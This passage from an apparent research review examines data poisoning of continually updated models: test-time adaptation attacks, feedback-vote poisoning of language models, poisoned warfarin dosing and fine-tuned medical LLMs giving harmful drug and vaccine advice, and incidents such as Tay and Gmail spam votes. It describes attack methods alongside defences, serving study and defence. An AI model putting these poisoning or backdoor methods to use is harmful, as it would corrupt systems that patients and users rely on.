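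On CIFAR-10, with two classes per task, blurring one class of the pair lowered final accuracy from 60.5 to 46.0 per cent, while blurring both lowered it only to 57.8 per cent. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the network learned to separate blurred images from sharp ones instead of learning what the objects look like. Accuracy also fell on classes that the attacker had not altered, from 62.3 to 43.8 per cent on earlier classes and from 63.9 to 50.2 per cent on later ones. When the same network learned all ten classes together, with the same images blurred, accuracy on the other tasks did not fall.

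The attack works well only if the attacker controls nearly all the data for the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80 per cent of the images in half of the task's classes was much less effective than blurring all of them. Mixing in old data also limits the damage. With a store of 2,000 clean images from earlier tasks, the attack lowered accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 task but hardly changed it on the others. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection is partly artificial, because an attacker limited to one task can never poison the store.

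The attack was hard to notice from accuracy alone. An operator who set aside part of each delivery for testing would also be testing the network on blurred images. In the experiments, accuracy on blurred images looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean images was much lower. A separate check, which measured how strongly a task changed the network's internal signals, detected 80 per cent of the fully blurred tasks and 60 per cent of the half-blurred ones.

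In medicine, the closest match to this attacker is a hospital or data supplier that provides all the cases for one update. An outsider whose images arrive among thousands of genuine ones would struggle to reach the required share. But since plain blur is enough, a badly focused scanner could in principle cause similar damage by accident.

### Sound that a sensor records as vibration

An attacker can also poison a model without sending it any files. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, attacked a small device that detects faults in a machine by learning how the machine normally vibrates. The device's neural network compresses each reading and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar vibrations more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error indicates a fault.

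A machine may have several normal modes, so the device tracks the average of its readings during an initial training phase. If the average moves too far, the device trains an additional network on the new pattern. A later reading counts as normal if any of the networks can reconstruct it.

The experiment used two cooling fans glued together, one with a weight on a blade to imitate a fault. While the healthy fan was running, a loudspeaker played a tone that made the vibration sensor register the faulty fan's pattern. The device classified the change as a new normal mode and trained a second network on it. When the faulty fan later ran, the device reported it as normal. Without the attack, it had reported the fault correctly.

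This is a physical example of a false drift alarm that triggers harmful training. The same team had earlier attacked a simpler device with a single network. The drift detection and extra networks, added to make the device more practical, gave attackers another way to attack it. Ino and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on other sensors, but they tested only this one. The attacker needed to be near the machine during training and to know what the fault would look like, and the user had to be leaving the readings unchecked. The experiment shows that the attack is possible on one test rig, but it provides no detection rates to indicate how reliably the attack works.

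### How test-time adaptation works

Test-time adaptation learns from unlabelled inputs, so an attacker does not need to influence any labels. Suppose a network trained on clear photographs receives a batch of 20 taken in fog. A common version of the method works as follows:

1. The network processes the batch as far as its first batch-normalisation layer, which rescales each internal signal z to (z − μ) / σ. A locked model uses a mean μ and a standard deviation σ stored during training. The adapting network calculates both from the 20 images in front of it, which removes some of the effect of the fog.
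2. At the end of the network, each image receives a probability p for every class.
3. The program measures how uncertain these predictions are by their entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33.
4. A gradient step changes a small part of the network, usually the scale and offset applied after each normalisation, so that the average entropy falls.
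5. The adapted network returns its predictions and starts the next batch with the changed parameters.

Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident in whatever it already predicts, right or wrong, so this method has the same weakness as training on pseudo-labels.

The normalisation step allows one user's image to change another user's prediction. For example, an internal signal might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across genuine images. A genuine image with a value of 0.7 is then rescaled to (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 2.0, which may be a strong sign of some class. If an attacker's image with a value of 2.5 replaces one of the other images in the batch of 20, the batch mean rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.45. The same genuine image, though unaltered, is now rescaled to (0.7 − 0.6) / 0.45 = 0.22, and the sign almost disappears.

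This distortion ends with the batch, because the network recalculates μ and σ for the next one. The gradient step has a lasting effect because later batches start from the parameters it changed. Only this lasting effect counts as malicious performance drift, but the early attacks relied heavily on the temporary distortion.

### The first attacks on test-time adaptation

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, placed malicious images in the same batch as genuine ones. In one type of attack, they chose one genuine image and tried to make the network give it a particular wrong label. On ImageNet-C, this succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the batch was malicious. In other versions, they tried to increase errors across the whole batch, or to change the prediction for the chosen image while leaving the others correct.

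The attacker in these tests knew the network's current parameters and could read the other users' images, as a malicious insider might. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues designed most of the malicious images around the normalisation statistics and ignored the gradient step. The 92 per cent is therefore a success rate against chosen images in the same batch, not a lasting fall in accuracy. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid this kind of attack, but they usually perform worse.

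*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker with less access, who trained a substitute model on the same data as the target and used it to prepare poisoned images. In one test, each item in the stream had a fixed probability of being poisoned, so the attacker did not control where the poisoned images appeared. Even low proportions of them reduced performance significantly. Feeding the model clean images afterwards did not always undo the damage, and in one case accuracy recovered only to 64.47 per cent.

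### Attackers with realistic access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that these experiments had probably exaggerated the danger, and proposed stricter rules for testing attacks. Under these rules, the attacker knows the network's design and original parameters, because many systems start from a public model, but cannot see the parameters as they change or other users' inputs. The attacker must also act while others are using the system, and every attempt counts towards a limit on submissions.

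Under these rules, the attacker keeps a private copy of the original model. After each submission, the attacker adjusts the copy until its probabilities match those the real system returned, then uses it to design the next poisoned images. These attacks worked about as well as attacks designed on the real model, so hiding the changing parameters gave almost no protection. Against TENT, a basic method that minimises entropy, attacks designed on the copy raised the error rate to 73.9 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for attacks designed on the real model. A medical model would be harder to copy if its original parameters were private or its endpoint returned only a yes or no, but the experiments did not test either case.

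Su and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10-C and spread the poisoned batches evenly through the stream. The table shows the error rate on other users' images under the most damaging attack on each method.

| Method | Main safeguard | Error without attack | Error under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | No updates | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| TENT | None | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| RPL | None | 21.0% | 72.4% |
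| EATA | Skips uncertain predictions | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | Keeps features close to those of the training data | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| SAR | Skips uncertain predictions | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | Averages over past versions, among others | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | Averages over past versions | 16.4% | 19.1% |

The choice of adaptation method made more difference than the attack. Under attack, TENT made far more errors than a locked model, which never adapts, while CoTTA and ROID still made fewer than half as many errors as the locked model. On ImageNet-C, however, even poisoned TENT had a slightly lower error rate than the locked model (78.0 per cent against 82.1 per cent). On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had a higher error rate than the locked model even without an attack (60.3 per cent against 46.2 per cent). Adaptation can therefore cause performance drift on its own, and researchers need a comparison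 with the locked model to tell how much of the damage comes from an attacker.

Adding safeguards to basic entropy minimisation one at a time produced a similar pattern. Under the attack that raised the error rate to 73.9 per cent, learning only from very confident predictions reduced it to 35.9 per cent. Also requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image reduced it to 20.1 per cent, and adding slow averaging over past versions of the model reduced it to 19.8 per cent, about the level without an attack. Su and colleagues designed a second attack whose images receive confident wrong predictions, so the confidence check reduced errors only from 54.1 to 46.2 per cent. All three safeguards together reduced them to 20.2 per cent. Neither attack targeted the slow averaging, and an attacker who prepared for it might do better.

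### Streams that already contain unrelated images

A public endpoint may receive unrelated images even when nobody is attacking it, and some adaptation methods are designed to handle them. In *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model*, Pi, Wang and Pi (2025) attacked one such method, which compares each input with stored examples of the known classes. The method puts inputs that resemble none of these examples into separate groups, so that the network does not learn to treat them as known objects.

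The attacker could not see the model's parameters but, over 100 rounds, submitted altered images, saw which predictions were wrong and adjusted the images accordingly. In the main tests, poisoned images made up 60 per cent of the stream. When the genuine images were CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial snow and the unrelated images were handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 88 to 24 per cent. With frost instead of snow, it fell only from 90 to 71 per cent.

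Pi and colleagues also varied the attack share, with these accuracies on the genuine images:

| Attack share | Snow | Fog | Frost | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 20% | 74% | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| 40% | 63% | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| 60% | 24% | 61% | 71% | 62% |
| 80% | 32% | 30% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 11% | 9% | 18% | 11% |

Larger shares generally did more damage, but with shot noise (random speckle), accuracy was much lower at a 20 per cent share than at 80 per cent, which suggests that the individual figures are unstable. More rounds also did more damage. At a 60 per cent share, accuracy was between 71 and 85 per cent after 50 rounds and between 5 and 43 per cent after 150. Limiting how often one account can submit images would therefore weaken this attack, unless the attacker used many accounts.

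Recovery also varied. After the attack, Pi and colleagues gave the model normal images. With fog, accuracy returned to 86 per cent, almost its original level. With snow, it fell further, from 24 per cent directly after the attack to 5 per cent. One possible reason is that the damaged model kept training on its own wrong predictions.

The CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C results need caution because the paper gives the same starting accuracies for both data sets in all nine combinations that the two tables share. Such a match is very unlikely and may be a copying error. The CIFAR-10-C results do not have this problem.

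### Unrelated noise compared with crafted inputs

Pi and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of unrelated inputs with crafted ones, though they did not set out to make one. Before the attack, the streams already contained unaltered digits, random noise or photographs of other objects. Accuracy on the genuine images was between 88 and 91 per cent with random noise in the stream, and between 72 and 87 per cent with photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the genuine images. Unrelated inputs seem to disturb this method more when they resemble the genuine images, but Pi and colleagues ran no test without unrelated images for comparison.

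Crafting the inputs made a much bigger difference. In a further test, the attacker altered the handwritten digits instead of the genuine kind of photograph. Accuracy fell to 1 per cent with fog, 4 per cent with frost, 8 per cent with shot noise and 47 per cent with snow, compared with 87 to 90 per cent in the same conditions when the digits were unaltered. So an input can do severe damage without looking like a genuine case, if the attacker designs it for the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the number of unrelated images was not the same in both tests.

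Su and colleagues tested poisoned images with and without a constraint that the network represent them in much the same way as genuine ones. The attack that uses confident wrong predictions needed this constraint. It raised TENT's error rate from 19.7 per cent to 54.1 per cent with the constraint, but only to 20.2 per cent without it. The attack that uses uncertain predictions raised errors to about 73 per cent either way. When the attacker worked only from the original model and did not update the copy, the constraint weakened this second attack, and the error rate was 37.3 per cent instead of 63.0.

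Crafted inputs therefore did more harm than unrelated noise wherever these experiments allow a comparison. The evidence is weaker for an attacker who sends holiday photographs to an X-ray model, because the closest test used a method designed to set unrelated images aside, which basic entropy minimisation does not do. None of these experiments tested equal numbers of unrelated and crafted images in a retraining loop that uses pseudo-labels.

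### Poisoning language models through user feedback

Language models, which generate text, can also learn from their users. Many services let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. In preference tuning, the operator trains the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The votes act as labels, so an attacker with an ordinary account can directly alter the training signal.

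*FDI* (2024) examined this risk in systems that write code and learn from which suggestions programmers accept. Earlier attacks on such systems planted malicious code in public repositories, where developers might collect it as training data. *FDI* reported that attacks through programmers' feedback were also feasible.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user could cause lasting changes in a model's answers to everyone, using only prompts and votes. The attack works because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives the desired false answer, then votes for that answer and against the others. Hillel and colleagues used this attack to insert invented facts, make the model more likely to write insecure code and plant false financial news.

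Of these attacks, this one comes closest to what an outsider with an account could do, because the attacker has no access to the training data, parameters or other users' conversations. But it changes particular answers and habits rather than causing a general decline in performance. A medical image model also returns a probability or a label, so its users cannot choose among differently worded answers.

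A single voter can have so much influence partly because feedback is spread across many subjects. An attacker who casts only 100 of a million votes still supplies all the feedback on an invented fact if nobody else asks about it. Similarly, a few false corrections to a medical model would hardly affect its performance on pneumonia, but they could outnumber the genuine corrections for a rare disease.

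## Poisoning experiments on medical data

Most poisoning experiments on medical data train a model once, on a prepared data set that already contains the poisoned cases. They leave out the inference endpoint and repeated updates, but they can express the damage in clinical terms, such as a wrong drug dose. Two of the older studies used warfarin dosing. Warfarin prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high, and the right dose varies widely between patients. A research consortium has pooled the records of more than 5,000 patients, and developers use these records to train models that predict the dose from a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines.

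### Wrong doses of warfarin

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). The model predicted a dose from a weighted sum of a patient's features. The attacker added invented patients to the training data and chose both their features and their doses, keeping every value within the normal range. A search program adjusted these values to maximize the trained model's errors.

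With an attack share of 20 per cent, the predicted dose in one version of the model changed by at least 93 per cent for three-quarters of patients, at least 139 per cent for half and at least 359 per cent for a tenth. The paper's summary calls these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles, so they are minimum changes. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a rise of 139 per cent would take it to about 72 mg. At an attack share of 8 per cent, the dose still changed by 75 per cent for half of patients, which would turn 30 mg into about 53 mg or 8 mg. A doctor would probably question a dose that had more than doubled, and even a basic release test should reject a model with errors this large.

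The attacker in the main tests knew the training data, but the attack also worked without this knowledge. When the attacker designed the invented patients from a separate set of warfarin records, the model's squared error was 9 to 30 per cent higher than in the original attack.

Control over the labels matters much more. If ordinary least squares, the simplest form of linear regression, were retrained with its own predicted doses as the labels for new cases, those cases would not change the model, so an outsider who could only submit inputs would achieve nothing. The attack requires someone who can write false doses into the records.

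Jagielski and colleagues argued that regularly updating a model makes it easier to poison. Their example was personalised medicine, where someone who controls a few devices could submit false measurements that affect the treatment of many patients. Their experiments did not include such devices or any model updates.

### A smaller error that is harder to see

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tests an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data. The attacker takes realistic patient records from a similar data set and changes their doses to the opposite end of the permitted range. Poisoned records made up 2 per cent of the data, about the share that one member of the warfarin consortium would control, since its 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7 per cent each.

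According to the abstract, this increased the mean squared error "to 150 percent", which means a rise by half. The warfarin tables instead report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct dose. Its median across seven types of model rose by about 30 per cent, from 8.49 to 11.07. The unit is probably milligrams a week, as in Jagielski and colleagues' figures from the same consortium. The rise by half agrees better with the results for all 26 data sets in the study, where poisoning 4 per cent of the cases doubled the squared error of most models and the error grew roughly linearly.

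An extra error of about 2.6 mg a week would not stand out in any single patient, but it adds up across a clinic. Müller and colleagues counted a prediction as acceptable if it was within 20 per cent of the correct dose. Poisoning reduced the number of patients with an acceptable prediction by a median of 21 per cent. The table shows four of the seven models and the effect of a defence called iTrim.

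| Type of model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poisoned | Error, poisoned data after iTrim | Change in acceptable doses from poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (linear) | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | −22% |
| Kernel ridge (non-linear) | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | −21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | −11% |
| Huber (linear, limits the pull of outliers) | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | +1% |

Müller and colleagues also tried a simpler attack from the earlier study, which places invented cases at the extreme corners of the data, where there are hardly any genuine cases. The attack damaged linear models but had almost no effect on more flexible ones. When 10 per cent of the cases were invented, a neural network's squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to fit both the invented and the genuine cases, as long as the two do not overlap.

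This result comes from tables of numbers, but it suggests that a flexible model might also learn wrongly labelled holiday photographs without much harm to its predictions for X-rays. The more damaging attack used realistic patients with false doses, which contradict what the model learns from similar genuine patients.

### Removing the cases that fit worst

Both studies defended their models by discarding training cases with large errors. Jagielski and colleagues' method, TRIM, fits the model to a random subset of the data, selects the cases with the smallest errors, refits the model to those and repeats until the selection stops changing. Its squared error was within 1 per cent of the clean model's for both main types of regression they tested. Older methods did much worse because the invented cases resembled genuine ones. In one test on house prices, the error with Huber regression was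 more than three times that of an undefended model, so its good result in the table above shows only that it resists a cruder attack.

TRIM also comes with a proof. Let α be the number of poisoned cases per genuine case. For the best possible fit of this kind, there is a group containing a fraction 1 − α of the genuine cases on which

mean squared error ≤ (1 + α / (1 − α)) × loss of the clean model

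With one poisoned case for every five genuine ones, α is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25. The proof holds however the attacker designs the poison, but TRIM does not always find the best possible fit.

Müller and colleagues objected that TRIM must be given the number of poisoned cases, which a real defender doesn't know. Guessing too low leaves poison in the data, and guessing too high removes genuine patients. Their version, iTrim, tries several guesses. As the guess increases, the training error drops steeply until the poison is removed, then levels off, and iTrim chooses the guess where the leveling begins. On the warfarin data, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51, almost the same as without an attack, and reduced the median loss of acceptable doses to zero.

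These defences work if most of the data is genuine. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this assumption makes most standard defences unsuitable for continual learning, where an attacker may supply nearly all the data for one task. If most of the patients in an update were invented, a method that keeps the best-fitting cases could keep them and discard the genuine ones. Like the fixed reference for the stored mean, this method could also reject correct new evidence, such as data from patients in a population with different genes.

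### Language models trained on false medicine

Language models learn medicine from large collections of text that nobody has fully checked. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on publicly shared models, so errors in the text can reach hospitals. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this risk in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) by planting false medical information in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reports that corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

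Poisoned text that makes up one part in 100,000 of the training data can be a much larger share of the text on a single topic. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A few false articles could therefore make up a large part of what a model learns about an obscure drug. The attack needs no hidden trigger, but it corrupts chosen subjects and is not designed to lower general performance.

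*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a news report on the study, calls for validation beyond conventional benchmarks. It describes a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. Poisoned training text does not affect this check, because the check is independent of the model.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned a later stage of training by fine-tuning existing models on summaries of 1,000 hospital discharge notes, each paired with a normal or a harmful answer. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs or ordered unnecessary scans. They then tested the models on 200 further notes. The table gives the results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

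| Recommendation | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |

After poisoning, Llama-3.3, the newest open model in the study, recommended the dangerous drugs in 94.5 per cent of cases, more than any of the older Llama-2 models. Hidden instructions in the prompt had similar effects on most models, but they leave the parameters unchanged and stop working when somebody deletes them.

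Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical exam questions after fine-tuning it entirely on poisoned answers for each task. They concluded that the poisoned and clean models performed at the same level. In the nine comparisons, the poisoned model did better three times and worse six times, usually by about three percentage points or less. The largest drop was 6.5 points, but the clean models differed from each other by almost as much on the same questions. A drop of 3.7 points in the model poisoned against vaccines is harder to attribute to ordinary variation, because the clean models were within 1.3 points of each other on that set. An attentive operator might have noticed from the exam score that something was wrong, but would have needed to ask a few direct questions about vaccination to find out what.

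The harmful behaviour became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75 per cent of the examples were poisoned. An outsider who contributes a few cases to a large hospital data set would poison a far smaller share. Yang and colleagues instead considered an attacker who fine-tunes a model and distributes the altered version.

The researchers tried two defences. Poisoned models tended to have larger weights, so the first defence shrank the largest weights. This reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 72 per cent for one task, but it worked less well for others. The second defence reworded each question before the model answered it, which reduced the success rate against fine-tuned GPT-4o by an average of about 43 percentage points. When the attacker included reworded questions in the fine-tuning data, the reduction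 was only about 10 points.

An attacker who can edit a model's parameters directly does not need poisoned data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts while maintaining performance on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires access to the stored model, which a user of an inference endpoint does not have.

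### Scans from changing hospitals

Researchers in medical imaging have tested automatic updates, but without an attacker. They usually study segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour on a scan. They use test-time adaptation to keep the model accurate on scans from new hospitals and scanners.

In *A3-TTA* (2026), a model that outlines the prostate adapted to scans from three sources in turn, then repeated the sequence. With the adaptation method TENT, results were worse in the second round, which the paper attributes to accumulated errors. CoTTA and SAR, which have more safeguards, remained fairly stable. The three methods ranked similarly when Su and colleagues attacked them with poisoned photographs, with TENT suffering by far the most. The safeguards that limit accidental drift in scans may therefore also help against an attacker, but nobody has confirmed this by poisoning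 the scans.

*When Online Adaptation Hurts* (2026) identifies the same weakness in medical segmentation, where wrong pseudo-labels build up as scans from new sources arrive. It proposes freezing the model's parameters and averaging predictions over several geometrically transformed views of each scan. Since nothing carries over from one patient to the next, a poisoned scan could not cause lasting drift.

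The paper also warns that clinics process scans in small batches, which makes updates to the normalisation statistics unreliable. Small batches would help an attacker too. In the earlier example, one malicious image in a batch of 20 reduced a genuine image's rescaled signal from 2.0 to 0.22. In a batch of four, the same image would raise the mean to 1.0 and the standard deviation to about 0.87, so the genuine signal would become (0.7 − 1.0) / 0.87 = −0.34, turning a strong positive sign into a weak negative one. Both examples illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements on real scans.

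### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 review by Farhad Abtahi and three colleagues, gives a much lower estimate of what an attacker needs. It reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60 per cent. It also reports that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months. The review draws on 41 earlier studies and contains no new experiments.

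The success rates come from a table covering six kinds of system, and they describe backdoors. Four of the five papers that the table cites directly mention backdoors or "trojaning" in their titles. A footnote defines success as the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that produce the malicious behaviour, so an attack could have a success rate of 60 per cent while the model correctly handled every patient whose data lacked the trigger.

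Little of the evidence is medical. For radiology and pathology, the table cites *BadNets*, a 2019 paper on backdoors, and describes the test data as variants of the CIFAR and ImageNet photographs plus "some medical imaging datasets". For clinical documentation, it lists standard language-processing data. The row on vision transformers, a type of image network introduced in 2020, cites a 2018 paper, so its figures must come from another source, perhaps the further references in the review's supplement.

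The review also states, mainly on the basis of an October 2025 paper on language models, that success depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their share of the data. This is plausible for a backdoor, because genuine cases do not contain the trigger and so do not teach the model to ignore it. The claim does not hold for general performance drift. In the stored-mean calculation, the review's example of 250 poisoned images in a million would shift the mean by only 0.0025 SD, even if every poisoned value lay 10 SD from it.

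If Müller and colleagues divided the warfarin records in the same way as their other data, their attack added about 66 invented patients to a training set of about 3,300 genuine ones. The same 2 per cent of a million records would be 20,000, so the warfarin results do not show that a small fixed number of invented patients would be enough to poison a much larger set.

The detection times are estimates that, according to the review, rest on expert judgement informed by the earlier studies and should not be read as empirical findings. However, the preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), listed them among the things its analysis "demonstrates". The abstract of the journal version says "we estimate", but a later summary in the same article again presents them as empirical. Nobody appears to have measured how long a hospital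 would take to notice a poisoned model.

### Staged visits and an AI scribe

The review applies these figures to eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, an insider adds poisoned X-rays to a hospital's image archive while the hospital collects data for continuous retraining. Another involves an AI scribe, which turns doctor-patient conversations into notes for the health record, and requires no insider or break-in.

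In this scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. The scribe records their stories accurately, and the health system later retrains its clinical models on the accumulated records. The staged visits make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. The review estimates the cost at 20,000 to 200,000 US dollars and argues that privacy and anti-discrimination rules would make it hard to look for suspicious patterns across patients.

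The scenario gets around the problem of labels because the recruits are healthy, so a doctor who examines them may correctly rule out heart disease. The record then links a description of cardiac symptoms to a harmless outcome. The label is true for the recruit but misleading for a genuine patient who describes the same symptoms, and checking the diagnosis against test results would find nothing wrong.

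It is unclear whether so few visits could change a model. The review relies on the backdoor studies for this claim, but those attackers could place an exact trigger in the training data. Here, the trigger would have to survive a conversation, the scribe's transcription and any processing before retraining. Doctors might also order tests that produce varied results, which would weaken the pattern. The review gives the scenario a low confidence rating and notes that it has no precedent. *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Karolinska Institutet's interview with Abtahi, describes the scenario as hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident, and Abtahi says in it that he is not suggesting such attacks are happening.

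### One-off poisoning and the full loop

None of these studies tested the whole retraining loop, from the endpoint to later patients, on a medical task. The table shows which parts each study covers.

| Work | How poison entered | Source of labels | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Invented patients added to the training set | Attacker | One training run |
| Müller and colleagues | Invented patients added to the training set | Attacker | One training run |
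| Alber and colleagues | False text added to a public collection | The text itself | Training on the prepared text |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmful answers in the fine-tuning data | Attacker | One fine-tuning run, by the attacker |
| *A3-TTA* | No poison | None needed | Repeated automatic adaptation |
| Scribe scenario in the review | Staged visits, hypothetical | Doctors' records | Later retraining, never tested |

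Only one of these studies updates its model automatically, and it includes no attacker. None of them poisoned a model that reads electrocardiograms or other physiological signals. Evidence on medical images is especially limited, because the dose studies used tabular data, the language-model studies used text, and the review's imaging figures come largely from ordinary photographs.

The missing steps could make an attack weaker or stronger than it was in the one-off experiments. Data gating or later genuine cases might limit the damage, while pseudo-labels might amplify it over several rounds, an effect that a single training run cannot show. The results also can't simply be combined to estimate the effect on the full loop. The dose attacks worked because the attacker set the labels, which an outsider usually cannot do, and the fine-tuning attack used a far larger share of malicious data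 than an outsider is likely to reach.

Researchers could run a direct test without risking patients' care. They could replay archived scans in order of arrival, add a known proportion of poisoned inputs and let the model retrain on its own pseudo-labels for several rounds. They would need to run the same sequence without the poisoned inputs for comparison. Adding equal numbers of unrelated and crafted inputs in separate runs would also show whether unrelated inputs, such as holiday photographs, can harm an X-ray model at all.

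## What happened to deployed systems that learned from live data

People have corrupted deployed systems through ordinary inputs, but the documented cases involve chatbots, spam filters and antivirus software rather than medical models. These systems took in material from strangers and used some of it to change their later behaviour, as a medical retraining loop would.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to an IEEE Spectrum article held by the AI Incident Database, engineers first trained it on anonymised public data and lines written by comedians. They planned for it to learn more language patterns from its conversations. Tay quickly gained more than 50,000 followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Within hours, users were sending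 it racist and misogynistic messages, and it was posting similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft gave more than one explanation for Tay's inappropriate replies. In an email quoted by Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The company later described a coordinated attack that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In another statement, it attributed the replies to Tay's learning.

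Much of the worst material Tay posted involved no learning. Anyone could make it post any sentence by telling it to "repeat after me", and a locked chatbot with that command would have done the same. A reporter who searched the tweets for The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest were produced this way.

Some other remarks are harder to explain because, as The Verge noted, nobody had asked Tay to repeat them. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". It also both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner. Tay may have picked up such language from users that day or from its original training data, which came from the public internet.

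Commentators still disagree about how much Tay learned. In 2016, the blog Exploring Possibility Space blamed poor testing and the repeat command. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* also argues that Tay was "backdoored, not turned", using "backdoor" loosely for the repeat command. It dismisses the unprompted examples as a few illogical sequences. MITRE takes the opposite view in its ATLAS entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB copies. According to MITRE, users filled Tay's data with offensive language through the repeat command, and Tay then used that language unprompted with innocent people.

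The disagreement is about whether the copied sentences entered the data that Tay later drew on. Settling it would require Microsoft's training logs, or Tay's answers to the same questions at the start and end of the day, and neither side cites either. Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers will attack an open learning channel within hours, but weak evidence that their inputs changed the model's parameters.

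Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and kept Tay offline, except for an accidental return during testing. It later released a different chatbot, Zo. Tay had a forerunner in *Bot or Not?*, a game Anthony Garvan made in 2014 whose bot learned from its earlier conversations. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* reports that Garvan admitted things went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit.

### Votes on what counts as spam

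Spam filters let users influence the labels more directly, by marking messages as spam or not spam. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google used these clicks in Gmail. The system combined them with the filter's own classifications, which are pseudo-labels, to count the spam and legitimate mail from each source. It turned the counts into a reputation score and sent mail from sources with very low scores straight to the spam folder.

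False "not spam" clicks could help a spammer by raising the sender's reputation score. In a simplified version, the score is the proportion of a sender's messages counted as legitimate, so a sender with 100 messages counted as legitimate and 900 as spam scores 10 per cent. If accounts the sender controls then mark 900 more messages as "not spam", the score rises to 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53 per cent. Gmail combined reputation with several other checks, so gaming this score alone would not have been enough to get spam through.

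Bursztein (2018), writing from Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spam groups were marking massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary between spam and legitimate mail in the company's filter. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how Google noticed them, how many accounts took part or whether the filter got worse. He recommended limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, but did not say whether Google had done so.

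These spammers wanted their own mail delivered, so theirs was an integrity attack. Laboratory work had already produced something closer to general performance drift. In *interesting paper*, a message to developers of the SpamBayes filter, Mason (2008) shared a study in which an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages made the filter useless. The attacker used spam full of dictionary words, which trained the filter to block genuine mail. Mason added that he had not seen spammers use such attacks. By 2018 Google was seeing poisoning regularly, but the attackers had chosen integrity attacks, which were profitable.

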